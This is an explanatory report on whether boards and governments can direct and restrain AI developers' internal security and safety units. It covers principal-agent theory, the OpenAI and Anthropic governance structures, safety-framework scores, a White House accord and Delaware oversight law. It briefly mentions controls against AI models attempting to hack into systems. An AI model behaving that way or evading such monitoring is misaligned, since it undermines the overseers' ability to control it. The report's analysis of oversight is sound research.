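# Can boards and governments direct and restrain AI developers' internal security and safety units?

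## What would it mean to direct an AI developer's security or safety unit?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ staff to keep that work from doing harm. Security staff protect the company's models and secrets, respond to intruders and investigate leaks. Safety staff study the models, test them for dangerous abilities and advise executives on whether to release them. The executives who set both groups' budgets and choose their managers also have products to launch.

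A board of directors has formal authority over those executives, and a government can pass laws that bind the whole company. But having authority doesn't guarantee getting one's way inside a particular team. Directors typically meet a few times a year, officials work outside the company, and the people who know what a team is really doing answer to someone else. Armies, police forces, government agencies and banks had this problem long before AI developers did, and most of the ideas for thinking about it come from people who studied those institutions.

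### The two kinds of unit

An AI developer's internal security unit protects its models, secrets and systems, handles intrusions, and investigates leaks and insiders. The most valuable thing it guards is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that hold what the model has learned, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists theft of weights among the ways a powerful model could spread, possibly before its release. It cites a report by the research organization RAND suggesting that developers could not yet hold off advanced attackers.

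An AI developer's security unit might receive an alert that one engineer's account has copied an unusual number of files from the servers that store the model weights. An analyst suspends the account and reads the logs to learn whether an intruder took over the account or the engineer copied the files. If it was the engineer, the analyst opens an inquiry into that person. The analyst's work can shift within an afternoon from keeping outsiders out to investigating a colleague, using largely the same tools.

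An internal safety unit consists of the staff who test models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, set safeguards, and advise on training and release. The capabilities that worry Schuett include finding and exploiting software flaws, giving instructions for biological weapons, and deceiving people. Shortly before a model's launch, for example, a tester might give it break-in exercises on practice networks and compare its success rate with the limits in the company's safety framework, the published rules on how much protection each level of capability requires. The tester would then recommend in writing that the company release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Schuett notes that the people who build a model often run the evaluations during training, while a separate team may test the finished model with prompts that the builders have not seen. The choice of tester matters because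 builders want to release their model and may unintentionally play down a bad result.

The usual chain of command runs from the unit to a manager, then to an executive such as a chief technology officer or head of security, then to the chief executive and the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sketches a version for AI companies in which research leads or product managers carry the lowest level of responsibility for risk and the executives in charge of research or product development carry the highest. It also includes a chief risk officer who reports both to the chief executive and directly to a risk committee of the board. Some boards have a committee for this purpose, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Regulators, courts and legislatures come last in the chain, and they mostly address a company as a whole and rarely one team within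 it.

People at each step of this chain can alter the instructions sent down and the information sent up. A government's order to guard the weights more closely would pass through the board, the chief executive, another executive and a manager before it changed the analyst's daily work.

### Directing, restraining, and two ways to fail

Directing a unit means setting its tasks, priorities, leadership or budget. Restraining means stopping a unit, or the executives who command it, from doing something they would otherwise do. For example, a board directs the safety unit when it orders the unit to test every new model for hacking skill, and restrains the chief executive when it forbids a launch until the tests are finished.

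Directing a unit and restraining it make different demands on an overseer. An overseer who directs a unit needs some way to judge effort and quality, because half-hearted work is hard to see from outside the unit. Restraint usually concerns an event that leaves traces, such as a launch or a search of someone's messages. But the overseer has to hear about the event beforehand, because nobody can recall model weights that the company has already published. In both cases, it matters whether the direction is credible, meaning that the unit and its managers follow it because they expect the overseer to enforce it.

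Control can fail in two opposite ways. A unit may be too weak to stop the company's executives, so that when testers find a danger, an executive can launch anyway without consequences. Or a unit may be powerful enough for whoever commands it to misuse. A security team that can read every employee's messages to find a thief can also use that access to find a critic, and a safety team that can veto launches could block a rival division's product on a pretext.

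The political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) described the military form of this problem in *The Civil-military Problematique*, which asks how a military can be strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it and subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. Measures that serve one goal tend to undermine the other. A bigger budget, wider access and a protected chief make a security or safety unit harder for executives to ignore, but also more dangerous if an executive wins control of it.

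The conflict is less severe than it looks, because some powers do more damage than others when abused. Abusing a power to refuse, such as withholding a sign-off, mostly causes delay, while abusing a power to search and monitor can end careers and silence complaints. A safety unit can do most of its work with a power to refuse, but a security unit cannot function without powers to search and monitor. Misuse is therefore mainly a risk with the security unit, and weakness is mainly a risk with the safety unit.

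### The three lines model

Large companies in other industries commonly use the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk. Its origins are unclear, but Schuett places them in the late 1990s or early 2000s and cites a 2003 report by the UK's Financial Services Authority as one of the first explicit mentions. He finds that the model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which failures of risk management had helped cause. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, released the current version in 2020.

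The people who make and sell the product form the first line. They run the day-to-day controls and are responsible for the product's risks. Risk specialists form the second line, and they advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, a unit independent of management that checks the company's controls and reports to the board. Under the IIA's text, the board protects that independence by hiring and firing the chief auditor, approving the audit plan and its funding, and meeting the auditor without managers present. Auditors must also decline to vouch for any activity they have recently run.

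The security and safety units at an AI developer do work that belongs to more than one line. The IIA lists information security among the roles of risk specialists, but an engineer who decides which accounts may access the model weights is running a control, which is first-line work. A safety researcher who builds a filter against weapons questions is also doing first-line work. When that researcher later judges whether the filter is good enough for launch, they are checking something that is partly their own work. The IIA permits such mixtures and asks only that everyone be clear about them.

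The limit the IIA places on independence matters more for a board. A company may have its head of risk report directly to the directors, and bank regulators sometimes insist on it. But the IIA says risk specialists are "never fully independent from management", because their advice and their limits are part of how managers run the business. *The Three Lines Model*, a companion paper from the IIA, describes people who set limits and write policy as "in the kitchen making sausages". Similarly, a direct line from an AI developer's safety chief to the board is useful, but it gives the directors one manager's view of her own department. They need somebody else for an outside view, which is the core of Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers.

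Schuett collects objections from critics who doubt that the model's lines work under pressure. Companies have tended to reward the first group for profit over caution. The specialists who should challenge that group are often too close to it, adopt its appetite for risk, or lack the skill to argue with it. Layers of checking can also create a false sense of security, since the people in each layer may assume that another layer has caught the problem. The strongest objection for AI is that risk specialists may not realize they see only what the operating staff choose to show them. A safety team is in that position when it tests the version of an AI model that the product team gives it, under a deadline the product team set.

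The model is widely used, but that is weak evidence that it works, so it is best read as a description of who should tell what to whom. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none, though he found some evidence that internal audit on its own helps. He also found no sign that the big technology companies had adopted the model by name. In his later paper, he reported that leading AI developers did not seem to have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function, based on public information at the time.

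### Control as a problem of principals and agents

Economists and political scientists use principal-agent theory to study why people in an organization obey those above them. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Magazinnik describes a principal who gives a task to an agent but cannot monitor the agent perfectly. As a result, agents may behave badly once they have the job (moral hazard), and the wrong people may seek the job (adverse selection). Schuett applies the theory to company boards, where part-time directors rely on what executives tell them, and executives may say what the directors seem to want to hear.

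Feaver applied the theory to soldiers in his book *Armed Servants* (2003). Samuel Huntington had argued in 1957, in what became the dominant account, that professional officers voluntarily submit to civilians and in return get autonomy in military matters. *Agency Theory*, an essay that applies Feaver's book to African democracies, notes that this argument risks being circular, since Huntington counts officers as professional partly because they submit. Feaver instead started from incentives. In his account, civilians decide how closely to monitor officers, and officers decide whether to obey based on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience.

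He called obedience "working" and departure from civilian orders "shirking", even when the people shirking work hard. An army shirks if it energetically pursues a goal the civilians never chose, or if it exaggerates the cost of a mission it dislikes to civilians who can't judge the cost themselves. The same could happen at an AI developer. A safety team might work late on research that its members find more important than the tests the board ordered. A security chief might tell directors that securing the model weights would take three years, because she would rather spend the money elsewhere. The directors would struggle to notice in either case.

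Feaver departs from the economists mainly on punishment, which they had treated as automatic. A civilian may catch a general in open defiance and still do nothing, because the general is popular or the fight would do too much damage. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examined two cases where they had little doubt that a general had been insubordinate. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but Bill Clinton left Colin Powell in his post after Powell scuttled Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

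An AI developer has at least two principal-agent relationships, one between the board and the executives and another between the executives and the unit. The chief executive is the board's agent and the security chief's principal, and can therefore use a perfectly obedient unit to disobey the board. Suppose the board rules that the company's lawyers must approve every leak inquiry, and the chief executive asks the security chief to look into one employee quietly, without them. If she complies, she is obeying him but helping him shirk his duty to the board. Asking whether "the company" controls its security unit obscures this, so the question has to be answered separately for the board's control of the executives and the executives' control of the unit.

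### A simplified test

Feaver's argument reduces, with some loss, to one inequality. Direction binds when

p × q × s > b

Here p is the chance that the overseer notices a departure, q is the chance that the overseer then acts, s is the penalty, and b is what the agent gains by departing. The left side is the penalty the agent should expect, on average, for departing. All four values are the agent's own estimates, so the agent will treat a determined board with a reputation for giving way like a timid one until the board proves that reputation wrong.

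A hypothetical chief executive is thinking of launching a model before the safety unit has finished the tests the board ordered. The numbers here are invented and the units arbitrary. He would gain 20 from launching early and lose 100 if penalized, and he puts the chance that the board finds out at one half.

| p | q | s | p × q × s | Against b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | fails |
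| 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | holds |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | fails (only equals the gain) |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 300 | 7.5 | fails |

If he thinks the board would act one time in five, the expected cost is 10 and he launches. If he thinks it would act three times in five, the cost is 30 and he waits. His decision changes at q = 0.4. In the third row, where the board seldom acts, even certain detection only raises the expected cost to equal the gain. Disclosure rules, audits and monitoring software could therefore all work perfectly and still fail to deter him.

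Heavier penalties may not help either, because raising s can lower q. In the last row the penalty has tripled, from a lost bonus, say, to dismissal, and the board is so reluctant to impose it that the deterrent shrinks. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe the same problem for voters. A voter who thinks the challenger would be worse has no forward-looking reason to remove the incumbent for past misdeeds. Directors who believe that nobody else can run the company are in the same position, and their chief executive knows it. A government whose only sanction is to shut down a developer it depends on has a similar problem, and might deter more with a fine that it would actually impose.

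Feaver thought his theory applied only where soldiers already accept civilians' right to punish them. *Agency Theory* disputes this, arguing that a weak civilian government can draw on outside support, as when the regional bloc of southern African states intervened in Lesotho in 1998 against a suspected coup. The essay concedes that such pressure has often achieved little; the African Union's measures against Mauritania after its 2005 coup did not reverse it. Even so, a board that cannot discipline its managers alone may similarly be able to do so with the support of a regulator or a court.

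An overseer can also reduce b, the agent's gain from departing from the principal's wishes. One control on Feaver's list is screening, which means promoting people who want roughly what the principal wants. Screening takes fewer resources than surveillance but is harder to verify.

The inequality treats every departure from orders as a bid for advantage, but many are honest disagreements. A safety chief who delays a test because she thinks the board ordered the wrong one is not weighing a gain against a penalty. Feaver holds that officers may argue but must then comply, because "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong". That right comes from elections, so an elected government can claim it, within the law, but a chief executive cannot. If a chief executive orders a security team to do something improper, everyone else should hope the team refuses, even though refusal counts as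 shirking in the model.

Many orders are also vague, and people fill the gaps from habit. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article on the American armed services, found that each of the four services interprets ambiguous policy through its own culture. Security staff from intelligence work and safety staff from academic research could in good faith read the same board instruction differently. Feaver counts honor among the things officers want, and it can keep them to their orders when disobedience is unlikely to be detected. But staff may feel more loyal to a founder, a profession or a cause than to the board, and then their sense of honor makes them less likely to follow the board's orders.

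Agents also respond to control. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected tacit bargaining to become more common as better technology let civilians watch more closely and officers felt they were losing autonomy. If a unit that follows orders still runs a risk f of wrongful suspicion, obedience protects it less, and the condition becomes (p − f) × q × s > b. With f at 0.2, the left side falls to 18 for the case that held in the table, and the condition no longer holds. Using the Los Angeles police as its example, *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* warns that outside monitoring can also make officials worry too much about being investigated. A tester with that worry writes reports for self-protection.

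Tight control may also reduce expertise. Magazinnik summarizes a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which officials become experts only if expertise gives them discretion, and only those with strong views about policy make the effort. Gailmard and Patty conclude that neutral competence does not exist. The model assumes an employer who cannot pay market wages, which hardly describes a leading AI developer, so it applies only in part. It does fit the many safety researchers who took the job because of their beliefs about AI's dangers. If a board takes away all their discretion, some will probably leave.

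### Police patrols and fire alarms

The rest of the inequality depends on p, which overseers can raise in two ways. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of how the US Congress watches government agencies, calls them "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, the overseer looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, the overseer sets up rules that let others complain, such as rights to information and standing to sue, and then waits for complaints.

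McCubbins and Schwartz argue, in Magazinnik's summary, that legislators prefer alarms because interest groups do the watching at their own expense, and members of Congress can spend their time on problems that constituents already care about and can credit them for fixing. They concluded that a Congress that seems to neglect oversight may be doing a good deal of it. In Feaver's theory, as the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* describes it, the more monitoring costs, the less intrusive it is likely to be. Patrolling an AI developer is very expensive because an inspector has to understand the models and computing systems about as well as the staff do. Boards and governments are therefore likely to rely on alarms.

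A patrol at an AI developer might be a scheduled attempt by hired hackers to reach the model weights, an internal audit of how the safety unit scores its tests, or a review by an outside assessor with standing access to the company. Alarms come from employees, journalists, customers and rival companies. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* counts whistleblowers among the alarms and describes inspectors general as the internal auditors of US federal agencies.

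Cameron and Gordon use the term "sentinels" for people who alert an overseer to problems, and report two standard weaknesses in relying on them. One is bias. Students complain to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but never when the mark is too high, so the professor hears about only one kind of error. Similarly, a product team will go to the chief executive when the safety unit holds up a launch, but no team will complain that the unit let its model through too easily. A unit that answers mainly to complaints will therefore drift toward leniency. The other weakness is crying wolf, where a sentinel with extreme views raises the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. Directors may come to ignore safety researchers who think every new model is reckless, even when the researchers are right.

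In Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections, a challenger's warning informs voters well only if they can verify it with almost no effort. Otherwise, the accused calls it fake and voters may ignore it. This condition is very hard to meet for claims about an unreleased model or a hidden security breach, because the evidence is on the company's own servers. An employee who copies that evidence to prove the claim is doing what the security unit exists to investigate.

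## What powers do boards hold over these units on paper?

Delaware law places a corporation's business under the direction of its board, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Their directors could replace the chief executive, cut the security budget or cancel a launch without any special clause allowing it. A developer's own documents set out who can choose and remove the directors, what executives must tell them and which decisions need their consent. Those details largely determine whether an executive expects the board to find out and act if its orders aren't followed.

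### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. A for-profit subsidiary later took over the business. In 2024 the company planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the subsidiary's business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed for changes, OpenAI left the nonprofit in control and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The terms appear in an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and in commitments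 that Delaware announced a day later.

The nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The agreement uses the word "sole" only for appointment, so shareholders may also be able to remove directors. The nonprofit's rights come with a special class of stock that only its board can decide to give up. The agreement has no rule on who chooses the nonprofit's own directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect them, so in practice the sitting directors fill vacancies. A state attorney general is the outsider best placed to challenge them.

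OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit's board. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Its other members were then Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch.

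The 2025 agreement is firmer. The committee can demand safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, even if the model falls within the limits in OpenAI's safety framework. The PBC and the nonprofit must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. An executive who wants to launch a model therefore effectively needs the committee's consent, and the committee can refuse without showing that anyone broke a rule. It is less clear whether the committee could also stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company. Its oversight covers both the development and the deployment of models, but the strongest measure the agreement mentions is halting a release.

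The committee has a strong power to restrain launches but much less power to direct OpenAI's security staff. It reviews security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". That phrase covers a rule on who may open the model weights, but it may not cover an inquiry into an employee suspected of talking to a journalist. The agreement does not give the committee a say in who runs the security unit, how much the unit spends or whom it investigates.

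The agreement also requires the PBC's directors and the committee's members to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interests. A director can therefore vote to hold back a product worth billions on safety grounds without worrying that shareholders will sue over lost returns.

This rule protects a cautious director more than it restrains one who is eager to launch. Delaware describes the mission as including distribution of the technology as well as its safe development, so a director who wants to launch can argue that delay would keep a useful medical tool from patients. People outside the boardroom can't easily tell whether his real motive is revenue. The agreement also doesn't define which issues count as safety and security, so the PBC's board could treat a cut to the testing budget as ordinary business.

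Kolter gets his information mainly from the PBC. As the committee's chair, he cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he may attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else the company tells them about safety and security. If a manager keeps a bad test result from the PBC's board, Kolter won't see it this way.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause of OpenAI's framework that lets the board's Safety and Security Committee require reports from executives, though the committee must suspect a problem before it knows what to ask for. OpenAI's 2024 update promised the committee regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. The nonprofit may also use the public benefit corporation's staff, research and models free of charge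 to support its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two about what it reasonably needs. That clause would arguably let the committee commission its own tests.

The nonprofit and the PBC can share most of their directors. Delaware required at least two members of the nonprofit's board, including Kolter, to serve on that board alone by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The others may sit on both. The same directors could therefore approve a product plan for the PBC and then decide, as the nonprofit's board, whether it was safe. To address this, the agreement provides for annual training on the duties these directors owe to each board. The PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers give the training.

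The states have a right to notice but no veto. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change in who controls the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, though the agreement doesn't specify how far in advance. Members of a nonprofit board committee are to be available to the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. The office can hire experts to review the major changes at the nonprofit's expense. If it objected to a change, its main recourse would be a lawsuit in San Francisco, so the value of three weeks' notice depends largely on whether the state is willing to sue.

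### Anthropic

Anthropic, also a PBC, has given an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The Trust has five trustees at full strength, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it said that sitting trustees would choose their successors after consulting the company.

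The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and its share generally carries no vote on other shareholder matters. To stop Dario Amodei from launching a model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them with people who agreed. Executives may doubt that the trustees would take a step as drastic as removing half the board over one launch.

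Anthropic's founders hold the other large block of power. In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus gives the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including elections for the directors the Trust does not choose. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates that public investors get the remaining 49.9 percent. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees, who hold another class of share with votes on a few matters, side with them. If that is right, the executives could overrule the Trust that is meant to check them with only their own staff's support.

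This arrangement ends if enough founders leave. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 consecutive days. After the transition, the founders' special share and the employees' shares disappear. The Trust would then have no comparable rival for control.

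The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust, which was designed to keep Anthropic's overseers independent, controls most of the board seats. Nasdaq therefore classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee, where she helps propose the directors who oversee her.

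The safety unit's working rules come from a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version Stelling and colleagues assessed required board approval for changes. It also created a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves decisions to train or deploy models and sees that the work has enough resources. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards go to that officer and the chief executive, who pass their decisions on to the board and the Trust. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, has governance commitments that Anthropic calls similar to the old ones.

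Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally when safeguards are not ready. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and says that it cannot promise to follow them alone. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's view that its first policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its ability to comply. A later version, published before Version 3, was already softer. It promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately.

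Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but any developer could use it to justify continuing, and Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that competitors are taking the same precautions.

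Anthropic (2026) later clarified, in version 3.1, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This freedom gives the board less leverage than a duty to pause would. Under the first policy, a director could tell the chief executive that the company's own published rule required a stop. Now a director who wants a pause has to persuade executives, who know far more about the model, that it is justified.

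The Trust gained some powers in exchange. Version 3.2 lets it request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are, and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic needs approval from both the board and the Trust if it decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that rivals already pose. This stronger check is close to a veto, but it applies only if executives acknowledge that reasoning.

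Anthropic's policy separates the company's own security plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it has declined to adopt unconditionally. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by its own employees. Its recommendations for the industry include controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting around their company's rules on using models internally.

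Anthropic can also rewrite this policy more easily than OpenAI can change its agreement with California, which neither side can end without the other's consent. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the revisions strengthened oversight, and frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast. But employees cannot be sure that a clause they rely on now will still be there at the next launch.

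### Google, Meta and xAI

Founders control the votes at the other large developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, in both cases through shares with extra votes. xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*, and The Straits Times reports that a public share sale at SpaceX concentrated power with Elon Musk. Zuckerberg can vote out the directors meant to restrain him, and Musk can probably do much the same.

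These companies' safety frameworks give their boards few explicit powers. Google DeepMind's refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates to the framework, without naming them or setting out their powers. Meta's commits the company to stop development if safeguards fail, but leaves such decisions to a leadership team that nobody is formally assigned to challenge. The commitment also applies only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already poses might not count. Under xAI's framework, the company "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risk is "material and unjustifiable". The framework provides for no structured reports to senior managers or the board. When xAI revised it in August 2025, the company replaced several firm promises with discretionary ones and gave no reasons.

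Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The five developers discussed here have approached oversight differently, as their percentage scores show.

| Developer | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
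| OpenAI | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 25 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 49 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 or less | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Meta | 10 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| xAI | 10 or less | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 |

On board oversight, nine of the twelve developers scored 10 percent or less. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored highly. OpenAI scored 90 percent because its framework lets the board review and reverse executives' decisions and demand reports. But it scored zero on internal audit, and a committee without its own auditors has to rely on the executives it is checking or on any outsiders it can bring in. The framework does provide for a Safety Advisory Group, a staff body that reviews test results and advises executives, but executives can make decisions without it. Anthropic's score of 25 percent predates version 3 of its policy and the committee described in its prospectus,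 and would probably be higher now.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and the researchers acknowledge that a company may run itself better than its framework suggests. This matters most for Google and Meta, which have had ordinary corporate controls for years. But it doesn't help outsiders much, because a government deciding whether to trust Google's safety unit can't give credit for a committee whose name and powers it doesn't know.

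### The White House Accord

All five developers have since promised a board committee. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

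The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders sets out four layers of oversight. A company runs controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by the models to hack into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from all these groups and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

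The Accord's arrangement looks like the three lines model with an outside auditor added, but without the board's control over the chief auditor's job and budget. The Accord calls only for a company to "empower an internal team", which could be the same safety unit that designed the controls. It gives the board committee no stated right to halt a release, a right that OpenAI's committee has. It also leaves "independent" undefined. If the chief executive is the shareholder who elects the board, a committee could contain no managers and still owe every seat to the chief executive.

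The accord also lacks an enforcement mechanism. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, and neither names the auditors nor sets technical standards for what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, so the firms facing the audits will help decide what an audit involves. *Trump's AI Accord* argues that the approach still has value because detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete and outside assessors can adapt. The signatories also accepted that turning the steps into law might later make sense.

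The Accord's four clauses concern how models behave. None covers what a security unit may do to the company's own staff, so a company could comply fully with the Accord while its security chief read employees' messages on the chief executive's orders.

### The Delaware duty of oversight

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe a duty of oversight, which shareholders can sometimes enforce in court, unlike a voluntary accord. The duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that the directors either utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. The plaintiff must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors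 knew they were not doing their job and were not merely careless. The judge in *Caremark* thought this was possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

The duty requires directors to set up a reporting system but doesn't cover the quality of their decisions, because judges don't second-guess a choice that directors made honestly and on reasonable information, even if it turned out terribly. Judges know less about the business than the directors do, and they see the decision only after it has gone wrong. If every bad outcome exposed directors to personal liability, few capable people would serve, and those who did would avoid sensible risks. Courts can more fairly judge whether the directors tried to find out what was happening. A board that hears its safety unit's warning, debates it and launches anyway has therefore probably met the duty, unless the directors knew that launching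 was illegal.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made directors' duty to monitor their company more demanding. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had seen repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports to the board. The company pointed to its safety manuals and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed anyway, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

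Two years later a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and left managers to decide when to raise it. The complaint also alleged that directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem. The court allowed the claims against the directors to go forward, and their insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Both rulings held that the allegations, if true, would be enough to make directors liable, but neither found any director liable.

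Safety and the protection of model weights are plausibly mission critical for a company that sells little besides AI models. A developer's board that received no regular reports on either would be in the same position as Blue Bell's board. The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic make it difficult to bring a claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors, and a committee set up under the Accord would do the same for the other signatories. Such a committee also creates a new risk for directors, who could be liable for ignoring the system they built if they knowingly leave auditors' reports unread.

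The duty of oversight is hard to use against AI developers because Delaware judges have mostly applied it to violations of law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, they refused to extend it to ordinary business risk. Food and aircraft are heavily regulated, but a dangerous AI model that breaks no statute might count as a business risk, so the duty will reach further as legislatures turn safety practices into legal requirements. The duty also does not bind every developer, since SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders to sue on its behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, whom her office identifies as all of humanity.

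In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that executives, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, within the area they run. A security chief who learned that someone had copied the model weights and knowingly kept it from the board could be sued personally, even if the chief executive had told her to stay quiet.

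## Have boards used those powers, and did it work?

OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Since then the SSC, the board's safety committee, has intervened in smaller ways that it mostly keeps confidential. Much of what outsiders know about the dismissal and the committee's interventions comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Current and former directors testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Directors of the other large developers have not faced comparable questioning about AI safety, so the public record of boards using these powers is mostly about OpenAI.

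### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their oversight. They gave no examples at the time. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, gave some at the trial, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered it for The Verge. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor. She said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She came to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

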